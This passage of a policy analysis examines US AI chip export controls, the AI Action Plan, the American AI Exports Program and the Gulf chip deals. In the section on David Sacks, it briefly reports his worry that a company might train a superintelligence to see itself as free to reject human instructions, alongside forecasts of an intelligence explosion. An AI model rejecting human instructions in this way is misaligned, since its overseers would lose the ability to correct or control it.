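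BIS withdrew the rule before it had a replacement, as a lawyer pointed out in the National Law Review, and did not publish a general one until November 2026. In the meantime, Chinese companies rented computing power in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly named among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, a much higher rank than the size of their economies would suggest.

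Providers of those services believed they were acting legally as long as they avoided military work, and they had little reason to think otherwise after the May 2025 policy statement. When BIS wrote a rule on rented chips, it claimed that a 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China had already covered some of this business. After eighteen months of uncertainty about what the next rule would require, companies now had to consider whether they had violated the 2023 restriction.

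## The AI Action Plan and the case for exporting the American AI stack

While BIS struggled to write a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, other officials set out their goals for AI exports in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on July 23, 2025. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program.

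Both documents promote the American AI "stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications that make up a working AI service. Biden's officials had also wanted other countries to use American AI, but they put security conditions first. The Trump administration worried more about losing customers.

### Who had to do what

The Action Plan is a list of more than 90 recommended actions. It names a lead agency for most of them but sets no deadlines, though the White House promised to carry them out "in the coming weeks and months". The executive order is binding on agencies and sets deadlines.

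| Task | Who leads it | Deadline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the exports program | Commerce, consulting the State Department and the White House science office | October 21, 2025 (90 days after the order) | Order and plan |
| Collect proposals from groups of companies | Commerce | 90 days after its public call | Order |
| Choose packages for priority support | Commerce, consulting State, Defense, Energy and the science office | None | Order |
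| Coordinate government financing | State, through a group of agencies | None | Order |
| Explore location checks on chips | Commerce, the science office and the National Security Council | None | Plan |
| Work with intelligence officials against smuggling | Commerce | None | Plan |
| Write controls on parts of chipmaking machines | Commerce | None | Plan |
| Plan how to get allies to match US controls | State, with Commerce, Defense and Energy | None | Plan |
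| Test frontier models for security risks | Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Plan |

According to the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the official text of the order, each group of companies had to offer a full-stack package with five parts:

- hardware, storage, networking and cloud services, with a statement of how much of it comes from American factories;
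- systems for collecting and labeling data;
- AI models;
- security measures for the models and systems;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

The companies also had to name the countries they wanted to sell to, explain who would build, own and run the data centers, and list the government help they wanted. If Commerce selected their package, they would get priority access to federal loans and guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, and feasibility studies. These forms of support already existed, and the order came with no new money.

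The order didn't loosen any export controls either. Companies in the program still had to follow BIS's rules, so a Saudi buyer of the best chips needed a license whether or not its supplier was taking part.

### Restrictions in the plan

The White House still supported export controls. It wrote that advanced computing power enables "novel military capabilities" and that the United States should deny it to foreign adversaries, much as BIS had said in 2022. Several of the plan's recommendations would tighten the controls.

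One of the plan's recommendations was for Commerce and industry to explore using location features in the chips themselves to combat smuggling. BIS had suggested ping times in the Diffusion Rule, but only as a way for owners of approved data centers to prove where their chips were. A check inside the chip could expose an owner who lied, but it would not stop a Chinese company from renting the chip over a network, because the chip would still be where the seller had sent it.

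The White House also wanted more inspections of buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially where BIS had no officer. It wanted new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, since the United States and its allies restricted the major machines but left many of their parts unrestricted.

The White House was tougher on allies. It wanted them to adopt American controls and not to "backfill" by selling adversaries what American companies could not. If they backfilled, it recommended using the foreign direct product rule against them, or secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its trade with another country. It also preferred agreements among a few like-minded countries to relying only on large treaty bodies.

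These threats are hard to reconcile with the plan's offer to export American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The Netherlands and Japan are customers for American AI, but they also make chipmaking equipment and would lose a lot of business by matching American controls. The White House did not say whether a country had to match the controls before it could buy a package. The threat of secondary tariffs may also make governments wonder how reliable an American supplier will be in ten years. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the new approach would need sustained diplomatic and commercial work to rebuild America's reputation.

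The plan's main break with the Diffusion Rule is that it sets no limit on how many chips a friendly country may buy and no control on model weights. The break was not complete, because the draft rule that Commerce withdrew in March 2026, which bore the plan's name, would have attached conditions to large purchases in almost every country.

### Why exports might preserve the American lead

Put together from the plan and its supporters' statements, the argument runs as follows:

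1. Governments and companies around the world are now buying their first large AI systems, and they will build their software around whichever chips they buy.
2. Changing suppliers later is expensive because programmers must rewrite that software and learn new tools.
3. A widely used system attracts more programmers, which makes it more useful to the next buyer. Its makers set the technical standards and earn money to spend on better chips and models.
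4. Buyers who can't get American chips will go to Huawei, and China will then have these advantages.

In the introduction to the AI Action Plan, the White House claimed that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It called a failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would drive countries to America's rivals. It offered no evidence for either claim.

The claim about software depends mostly on CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's chips. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that Nvidia owes its position to good chips and to CUDA, which researchers and AI developers prefer. Programmers have been writing AI software for CUDA for well over a decade, and moving it to another company's chips takes work.

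Models are much easier to replace than chips. A hospital that uses an American chatbot over a network may need to change only a few settings to switch to a Chinese one. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Selling chips and models together may help keep buyers on American models, but a buyer who owns the chips can run any model on them.

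The claims about switching and about Huawei are also in tension. If leaving Nvidia is hard, an Indian company that already depends on CUDA won't move to Huawei just because Washington delays its next order. But if leaving is easy, selling to that company now won't tie it to American technology for long. The argument works best for buyers who haven't chosen yet. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September 2026 that Huawei had bid to build AI data centers for the Egyptian government and that Washington was scrambling to make a counteroffer. Huawei is clearly competing for such customers, but the bid doesn't show how many chips it could deliver or whether American restrictions had anything to do with the bid.

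Even if all four claims are right, they don't show that the Diffusion Rule was a mistake, because it still let Tier 2 countries buy American chips, in very large numbers if their companies won approval. It would have driven buyers to Huawei only if they had refused the conditions or needed chips faster than BIS could approve them. The White House also wanted conditions, writing that export deals should meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". It did not specify them, so buyers could not yet compare them with Biden's.

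### Kratsios, Lutnick and Huang

Kratsios mostly talked about standards. The day after the order, he said that American companies had the best chips, cloud services, models and applications, and that the country should "share it with the world", according to GovCIO's *White House Science Chief*. He expected other countries that used American technology to take a similar approach to AI regulation and innovation.

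Kratsios kept to this view in 2026 and criticized the Diffusion Rule more harshly. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he said that President Trump had repealed a framework that "prevented AI exports" and put India in "a supposed second tier". India was in Tier 2, but the rule would have limited exports to India, not prevented them, and BIS had not yet repealed it in February 2026.

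Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the argument for dependence more bluntly. He told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese companies enough chips to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. He was defending sales to China, which the exports program does not cover, but he relied on the same claim, that developers who build on American technology find it hard to switch. Saying this in public was odd, because it gives governments a good reason to buy elsewhere.

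Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips, and he is less worried than the administration about losing an AI race. Woodhouse quotes him in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* as asking on CNN in 2025, "Does it really matter who gets there first?" He thought that in the end it did not. If he is right, the government has little security reason to restrict chip exports, but also much less reason to subsidize them.

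Woodhouse finds Sacks's position harder to understand. Sacks has said that if China wins the AI race, the United States will probably no longer be the world's leading country, yet he wanted Nvidia to be free to sell Chinese companies all but its latest chips. His position makes sense if the race is mainly about customers and selling China a few older chips would hurt Huawei more than it would help Chinese developers. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, made this argument in more detail.

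### Market share as the measure of the race

Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, told a conference on September 16, 2025, that the world should use American chips and models and "not Chinese models or Chinese chips", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). The next day, he said of the AI race that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring market share by counting the tokens that models process for their users.

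Measuring market share in tokens has practical problems. Nobody can see how much people use Chinese chips and models, especially if they run open models on their own computers. The result also depends on which part of the stack one counts. If a Malaysian data center runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, its tokens count toward America's share of the chip market but not its share of the model market. Krishnan wanted America to lead in both, and a single count of tokens can't show whether it does.

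Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) noted that using market share as the measure of success rewards American companies for global sales, including sales to China. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objected at the same event that selling chips to China defeats the purpose, because Chinese developers can use even older chips to improve their models and then win customers for the whole stack. Krishnan answered that the sales slow Huawei's progress by taking revenue from it.

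Chip sales to China could both help Chinese developers and take revenue from Huawei, and which effect is larger depends on the quantity sold. Krishnan had said the day before that China would get only older chips such as Nvidia's H20, and not "in enough quantity" to matter. But if the sales are too small to help Chinese developers much, they are probably also too small to take much revenue from Huawei. His argument works only if there is some middle quantity at which Huawei loses more than Chinese developers gain, and he didn't say what it was.

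Axios also found it inconsistent that the government was demanding a share of chipmakers' revenue from sales to China, because this takes money from the American companies whose research those sales are meant to fund.

Krishnan's later statements suggest he had not changed his mind. In March 2026, looking back on a year in the job, he still listed "the AI race" among the large problems people could tackle together, New India Abroad reported.

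### Sacks on fast takeoff

Market share matters most in a long competition among several companies. It would matter much less in a fast takeoff, in which one company's AI suddenly becomes good enough to improve itself and leaves the others behind. On August 9, 2025, Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a fast takeoff to AGI "were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) has the full text of his post.

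He gave several reasons:

- The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks.
- Companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought impossible during a fast takeoff.
- Models were specializing in different things, such as coding or mathematics.
- People still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the results.

Sacks thought this was close to the best case because five large American companies were competing, none had all the power, and open models offered most of the ability at a fraction of the cost. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Krishnan was less careful and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been proven wrong.

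Sacks did not mention chip exports in the post, but his view makes them easier to defend. If no developer can pull far ahead of the rest, a country that buys many American chips may become a competitor but is unlikely to gain a decisive lead.

Sacks's evidence shows that a fast takeoff had not started by August 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one would start later. Most people who predict a fast takeoff expect it after AI can do a large part of AI research, which the models of 2025 could not. Until then, both they and the skeptics would expect close competition and models that need a lot of supervision, which is what Sacks saw.

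Expert opinion has since moved against him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people reconsidering their forecasts that November after a report from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Later that month, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked two researchers how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. These are only forecasts, and no runaway leader has appeared. But "were wrong" was too strong if even the more skeptical of the two sees a one-in-five chance within about two years.

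Sacks changed his emphasis more than his policy. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race. By June he had left the government, and Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that he put the American lead at six to nine months and feared that overregulation would end it. Mint reported in *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI* that he also mocked Anthropic that month for warning about AI that designs its own successors while continuing to build it. He was criticizing the company's behavior and didn't argue there that such AI was impossible.

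In September 2026 he told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that China would race ahead if American companies paused, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. But he also said that companies that can't control their AI should not build it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic article, quotes him as worrying that a company might train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. According to the same article, he had called loss of control a legitimate concern in May 2025, but said people had hyped it far beyond the evidence. So he had never ruled out superintelligence, and by late 2026 he was talking about it as something a company might build.

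The administration also sounded more worried about China by then. Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands* reported in August 2026 that officials were considering a ban on Chinese models and warning that Chinese laboratories were quickly closing the gap. A ban might protect American users, but it would not win customers abroad.

### AGI and frontier risks in the plan

The terms AGI and superintelligence do not appear in the Action Plan or the executive order. The White House promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", and President Trump's opening statement calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This ambitious language is about industry, science and national power. The White House also wrote that AI would improve workers' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". Someone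 who expected AGI within a few years would find that hard to believe, although the plan includes retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The White House's view of the dangers of frontier models was much closer to the Biden administration's. It wrote that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future" through cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. BIS had listed almost the same risks in January 2025.

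Under Biden, BIS wanted to require licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump White House instead wanted to recruit researchers to test models and to study the flaws that foreign models might bring into American infrastructure. It recommended that laboratories receiving federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also wanted research into how AI systems work and how to control them, admitting that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer.

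The White House also encouraged companies to publish their models' weights, though it left the decision to each developer. It thought American open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. BIS had only exempted open models from its control, but the White House saw them as a way to win users.

Much of this approach rests on the White House's statement that the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. If the American lead is that short, keeping weights secret delays adversaries only briefly, and the government should use that time to find out what the models can do and prepare defenses. But a short lead also weakens the plan's case for exports, because it gives foreign customers less reason to stay with American models.

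### Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion

Supporters of exports could cite Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading an important technology through their economies, and that inventing it first matters less.

Ding sets this against an older theory about leading sectors, in which a country dominates a new industry early, earns very high profits while it has few competitors, and turns them into economic power. He thinks this theory is wrong for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in almost every industry, and need many other inventions and changes before they pay off. The gains take decades to arrive, and the largest go to the country where ordinary factories, offices and farms make the best use of the technology.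 Ding thinks a wide base of people with the right engineering skills matters more than a small group of brilliant inventors.

He tests the theory on three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt machines, and it pulled ahead.
- In the second, Germany led in important parts of chemistry. The United States spread machine tools and standardized production across more industries and became the largest industrial power.
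- In the third, Japan took a large share of the world market for memory chips and consumer electronics. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake them, but the United States put computers to use more widely and stayed ahead.

The theory partly supports critics of the Diffusion Rule. If power comes from decades of adoption, a one-year lead in the size of training clusters matters less than BIS thought. But the race for foreign customers would also be less urgent.

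Ding's argument does little to support selling abroad, because it concerns adoption at home. When a Brazilian hospital uses American AI to treat more patients, Brazil's economy becomes more productive, while America gets revenue and perhaps some influence. Those benefits are real, but Ding rejects the leading-sector theory, which emphasizes profits and market share. Japan is an especially difficult case for Krishnan's argument, because it had a large market share in several industries and still fell behind. Britain banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843, so it rose without following anything like the Action Plan's advice.

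Exports could still help adoption at home indirectly. Foreign sales spread the cost of designing chips over more customers, which may lower prices for American users, and foreign programmers write tools that Americans can use too. When chips are scarce, though, each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer for American companies to buy. Ding's historical cases don't show which effect is larger.

The Action Plan's recommendations for the domestic economy fit Ding's theory much better. There, the White House wrote that the obstacle to using AI was "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organizations. It proposed places where companies could test AI under looser rules, national standards for particular industries, and AI training through schools and apprenticeships. Ding would probably put additional money into these measures before lending it to foreign data centers.

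## How the American AI Exports Program works

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to find groups of companies that could sell complete American AI systems abroad. Commerce began accepting proposals on April 1, 2026. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, set out the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). BIS, which restricts exports, is also part of Commerce. By November 2026, Commerce was calling the program the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence".

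Groups of companies, which Commerce calls consortia, put together packages. Commerce decides which packages to list, and American officials show the list to foreign governments and companies. Interested buyers then have to negotiate a contract with the sellers. The April call was for "pre-set" consortia, which offer a package on a standing basis and don't need a buyer when they apply.

### Forming a consortium

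Suppose a cloud company wants to sell Kenyan hospitals a system that helps doctors read X-rays. It can lead a consortium if it is an American company, has its main offices in the United States and has no foreign parent. It must also affirm that it has done business abroad and can deliver in several countries. The leader, or "anchor member", submits the proposal and deals with the government on behalf of the others. The American subsidiary of a German company could join the consortium but not lead it.

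The other rules on membership are loose. A consortium has no required legal form or minimum size, and one member can supply several parts of the package, so a company with a product for every part could presumably apply alone. Companies can join any number of consortia. However, the largest supplier of each part, by value, must be a member.

The Kenyan firm that installs the equipment does not have to join, and the cloud company usually doesn't have to name it. But no member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern" (a legal category that includes China) or have a majority owner from one. Applicants have to name only some of their outside suppliers, so Commerce relies on the applicants to check the rest.

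### The five layers

A package must cover five "layers", and the rules on who may supply them differ:

| Layer | What it includes | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | Normally an American company as the largest supplier, with at least 51 percent US content as the benchmark |
| Data | Tools for collecting, cleaning and labeling data | Any company not based in a country of concern or majority-owned from one |
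| Models | Large general models or specialized ones | A company at least 51 percent owned and controlled by Americans, with an exception for open models |
| Security | Protection for the models, data and equipment | Same as for data |
| Applications | The finished product, such as software for hospitals or farms | Same as for data |

Foreign companies can supply three of the five layers of an American package without special permission. In the Kenyan package, for example, the X-ray software could come from a German company and the security tools from an Israeli one.

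The rules are strictest for models. For the other layers, the International Trade Administration excludes companies with a majority owner from a country of concern. For models it left out the word "majority", so a smaller Chinese stake might disqualify a developer if it brought some control. An exception for open models lets an American company include a foreign developer's model if the American company adapts it, secures it and supports the customer. A consortium could offer an open model from the French company Mistral on those terms, but not one from DeepSeek.

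These rules apply to what the consortium sells, so the Kenyan hospitals could still run a Chinese model on the hardware later. They don't have to buy the whole package, because the International Trade Administration allows individual sales to include only some of the layers, such as the American chips alone.

### American content in the hardware

The hardware layer also has an American-content test. Commerce will presume that the package has enough American content if the consortium shows, "through reasonable efforts", that at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services.

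Suppose the hardware for the hospitals costs $100 million, of which $60 million is for chips made in Taiwan and the rest is for equipment made entirely in the United States. If none of the chips' value counts as American, the US content is 40 percent. To reach 51 percent with the same chips, the consortium would need about $62 million of American equipment. Designing the chips in California might add little to the US content, because the definition is based on manufacturing.

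Since Taiwan makes most advanced chips, a strict 51 percent rule could have excluded many of the systems the program is supposed to promote. The International Trade Administration avoided this, but its wording was unclear. In one part of the call it listed the hardware test as a requirement, with an exception for certain foreign companies. In another it wrote that a proposal below 51 percent is "not automatically disqualified" and that one above it is not automatically accepted. The 51 percent figure is probably best understood as a target. If Commerce finds a package falls short, it may ask the consortium to change it.

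The consortium can include some hardware from companies in a country of concern but must disclose it. This presumably allows a Chinese power supply or cable in an otherwise acceptable server.

### Foreign national champions

Many governments want their own companies to run their country's AI systems. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to share a "trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world." A system does not seem sovereign for a country such as Kenya if American companies must own the models and supply most of the hardware.

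The main concession is a category called National Champion Enterprises. In exceptional cases, Commerce can accept a package in which a foreign company is the largest hardware supplier or provides the models, but only for that company's home country. The consortium has to explain why the company's participation would serve American interests, and the Secretary of Commerce has to agree.

The program's name is easy to confuse with the list of American "AI national champions" that the administration was reportedly also preparing in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, names Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as likely members of that list.

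### Markets, security and other contents of a proposal

Each proposal must name at least one target country or regional bloc and identify the foreign competition there. The cloud company could name Kenya, or Africa as a whole. The International Trade Administration wrote that a proposal will generally be stronger if it targets a market with proven demand, where American diplomacy could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Egypt, where Huawei has bid to build government data centers, seems to fit. But Commerce can also approve packages for countries where no Chinese company is competing.

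The proposal must include the operating plan and the list of requested help that President Trump's order called for. It must also explain how the package advances the order's goals, which export controls might apply and how the members will comply with them.

Letters of intent from buyers are optional, as are plans for training local workers or supplying power to the data center.

The program's security requirements are much less detailed than the Diffusion Rule's. The consortium has to describe its privacy and security measures and the standards they meet. The International Trade Administration gives as examples the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NIST's catalog of baseline controls for federal computer systems. It also accepts "comparable frameworks" suited to the target market. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS had wanted approved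 data centers to have guards, vetted staff and yearly outside audits, and to submit inventory reports.

Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a consortium without a buyer has no site to secure. BIS can still attach security conditions to an export license, but only for sales that need one. Chips for a Kenyan hospital generally did not need a license, because Kenya was outside the 40 or so countries where BIS still enforced the requirement.

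### Review and the national-interest decision

The cloud company sends its proposal to Commerce's National AI Center. The department has since renamed the center and wants it to be the main national gateway for these exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The steps are:

1. Commerce checks that the proposal is complete. In one place the call allows 14 business days for this and in another 14 days.
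2. Officials review the substance and consult the State Department, the Department of War (formerly Defense), the Energy Department and the White House science office.
3. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether the package is in the national interest. Commerce "intends" to finish within 60 days of finding the proposal complete.
4. Commerce notifies the companies. Those it turns down can revise the proposal and try again.

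To decide whether a proposal is in the national interest, Commerce considers whether it follows the program's rules, whether it could advance the order's goals, how it handles national security risks, and how good its cybersecurity is. Officials can weigh these factors differently for each proposal and target market. They don't score proposals or rank them against each other, and the call sets no limit on how many packages the Secretary can approve.

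The department has so much discretion that a company can't predict very well whether it will succeed. But the system suits a department that wants to offer many options, since it can accept several similar packages and let foreign buyers choose.

Commerce named its first selections on November 16, about two months after its last target date. A consortium that applied on the final day, June 30, was due a decision around September 19 if Commerce used the full 14 business days for its first check. Companies that applied in April waited longer, even though Commerce had promised to consider proposals as they came in. The targets were not binding, and officials had more proposals to read than they had expected.

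### Advocacy, licenses and financing referrals

The Commerce Department puts the chosen packages on its menu, and American commercial diplomats present them abroad. Officials can then give a package one or more kinds of help when they judge that it serves American interests. They may introduce the companies to foreign ministries, feature them at official events, give priority to license applications for particular sales, or refer the companies to federal lenders.

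The International Trade Administration does not guarantee that BIS will approve a license, that a federal lender will provide money, that American officials will argue for a chosen consortium in any particular case, or that a foreign buyer will choose it. Commerce may also support a competitor, including one outside the program. On the program's website, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* says chosen groups "receive priority access to federal financing", but the call promises only priority in making referrals.

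Priority moves a license application up the queue at BIS without changing the standard for approving it. This could save months for a data center in Saudi Arabia, where licenses for large orders have come slowly, but it would not help the Kenyan hospitals, because the seller would probably not need a license.

On the day Commerce named the consortia, BIS announced license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This gave companies with an approved package for Southeast Asia an advantage over those without one.

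One part of Commerce recommends a package to a foreign government, and another, BIS, may then have to refuse the sale as too risky. BIS reviews applications together with other agencies, which gives some protection against this conflict, but a refusal would embarrass the department more once the Secretary has declared the package to be in the national interest.

### Federal money and the Export-Import Bank

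President Trump's order provided no new money, so the program's staff will "help route and expedite financing requests to the right agencies", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Accelerating American AI across the world*. Each agency applies its own rules. The International Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes and insure projects against political risk, mostly in poorer countries. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies.

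The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export credit agency, is the most obvious source of a loan for a consortium's customer. Its financing for AI exports is called ExportAI. EXIM mainly offers direct loans to foreign buyers, guarantees that repay a commercial bank if the buyer defaults, and insurance for American sellers whose customers don't pay. For large purchases, it normally covers up to 85 percent of the contract, and the buyer pays the rest up front. If Kenya's health ministry bought a $20 million package on these terms, it would pay $3 million at the start and could borrow up to $17 million.

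An EXIM loan can decide a sale, because Chinese equipment makers often offer buyers financing from Chinese state banks. With this in mind, Congress set EXIM a goal in 2019 of reserving at least a fifth of its financing for a program to compete with China, with AI among the eligible fields. AI exporters could therefore apply to EXIM before the American AI Exports Program existed, and companies outside the exports program still can.

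EXIM's charter also requires it to supplement private lenders and not compete with them. Applicants for its larger loans have to show why they need EXIM financing, for example because commercial banks won't lend to the buyer or because a foreign rival has government financing. The April call has no equivalent requirement.

### Consortia for a single deal

Commerce announced two kinds of consortium in March 2026. The "on-demand" kind forms to pursue a particular foreign opportunity and needs to supply only the layers the deal requires. If the Kenyan hospitals already had servers and wanted only a model and the X-ray software, two American companies could apply together without finding partners for the other layers.

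Commerce left on-demand consortia out of its April call and said it would issue rules for them later. It scheduled their applications to open on November 30, 2026, eight months after applications opened for pre-set consortia. According to IT之家's summary of the November announcement, both kinds receive the same support: priority for licenses, financing referrals and help from American diplomats.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), on-demand consortia would respond to an opportunity "identified by the Program". That would have let officials steer companies toward countries that mattered to Washington. The program's website later referred only to an "identified export opportunity", without saying who identifies it, and Stan describes the new route as a way for companies to apply for single deals. If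 companies can bring deals they have already found, Commerce will have less influence over where the program's help goes.

### Seventy-eight applications and 33 selections

Commerce had received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "probably three times" what officials had estimated. The applications came from major AI companies and small and medium-sized businesses, IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

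On November 16 Commerce chose 33 consortia, or 42 percent of the applications. If Fogel's estimate was right, officials had expected only about 26 applications, fewer than they approved. Stan calls the 33 the first group, so some of the remaining 45 may still be under review.

Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia, according to the Free Press Journal's count from Commerce's published list, so several lead more than one. The leaders include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks, the data company Snowflake and the business software company Salesforce. Few of these companies are known mainly for hardware, although chips are the part of the stack where foreign buyers have the fewest alternatives. This is probably because the rules let a software company lead if it brings in a hardware supplier, and let a chipmaker supply many consortia without leading any.

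A single company can provide much of a package, as Salesforce does. Its package runs on its own cloud system, and Informatica, a data company Salesforce bought in 2025, manages the data. Customers use models from Salesforce or other developers through Salesforce's existing platform for AI agents. Salesforce could have offered most of this to a foreign government without the program.

The companies Commerce selected won access to government support, not an export contract, according to the Free Press Journal. Neither it nor Stan reports a signed contract in the days after the announcement. Commerce did announce an agreement that month to allow tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to go to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026), but that was a deal with Qatar's government, like the earlier Gulf agreements.

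The Foreign Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's corps of trade diplomats, has to present the packages abroad. It has only about 200 people and is present at about a third of American diplomatic posts. Fogel said at the hearing that its offices cover about 95 percent of the world economy. But the same people also help exporters of everything else, and the hearing raised doubts about whether the State and Commerce departments had enough staff. The countries without an office are mostly small and poor, and American companies probably need the most help there.

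### Deals that companies would make anyway

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration has to treat the program as economic statecraft, or it will become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their article came out on June 11, 2026, before Commerce had chosen anyone, so it was a warning about the program's direction.

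Their objection is serious because government help accomplishes something only if it changes the outcome. If Microsoft would have won a contract in Poland by itself, a visit from the ambassador adds nothing to American influence there. American diplomats could have spent that time on a sale that was in doubt, and moving one license application up the queue at BIS moves another one down.

To use the program as a tool of foreign policy, Commerce would presumably have to choose priority countries first and then companies. It would favor countries where a Chinese supplier has a real chance of winning the sale, or where the sale would fail without a loan or an introduction. It might also ask the buyer's government for something in return, such as better security for the chips.

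Some of this is already in the April call, which favors markets where American officials could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology. But that is only a preference. Commerce can approve any number of packages for any market, and applicants don't have to show that they need help. The requirement that a leader have already done business abroad also favors companies that can manage without the government's help.

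The November selections fit the warning fairly well. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades, and Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. Being on the list could still help them in places where they have no contacts, or reassure an official nervous about choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. The smaller companies Fogel mentioned would gain more from an introduction, if Commerce chose any of them.

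The pre-set consortia don't yet provide enough evidence to settle the question, since they had no buyers when they applied. The first contracts would be better evidence, especially whether the buyer had a competing Chinese offer and whether the seller already did business in the country.

The risk is greater with on-demand consortia, because they start with a particular sale, which the companies may have been negotiating for months. Commerce could reduce the risk by asking these applicants, as EXIM asks its borrowers, why the deal would fail without the government's help.

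## Chip sales to the Gulf states and to China

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies in most countries could again buy any number of AI chips without a license. The main exceptions were companies in China and the Gulf states, which had needed licenses since 2023. BIS published no formula for how many chips the Gulf states could buy. American officials negotiated the amounts, seeking investment as well as security. In the talks with China, they also sought minerals and a share of the revenue.

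### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

President Trump toured the Gulf in the same week that BIS dropped the rule. On May 13, Nvidia said it would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. This was the first phase of a plan for up to 500 megawatts of data centers and several hundred thousand chips over five years. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, agreed to supply chips for another 500 megawatts in a deal worth up to $10 billion. The White House said Saudi Arabia had committed to invest $600 billion in the United States.

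Two days later, the American and Emirati presidents announced a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. A campus of that size could run about 3 million H100s. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build it, and American companies would operate much of it. OpenAI and its partners planned to use one gigawatt for a project called Stargate UAE and hoped to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

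The two governments announced the size of the campus but not the number of chips. Reuters reported that under a preliminary agreement the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies building data centers in the country.

According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion, and to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The first promise is much vaguer than the conditions BIS had published for approved data centers under the Diffusion Rule. The second in effect requires Emirati investors to fund as much computing capacity in America as they get in Abu Dhabi.

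### Gulf licenses and the old quota

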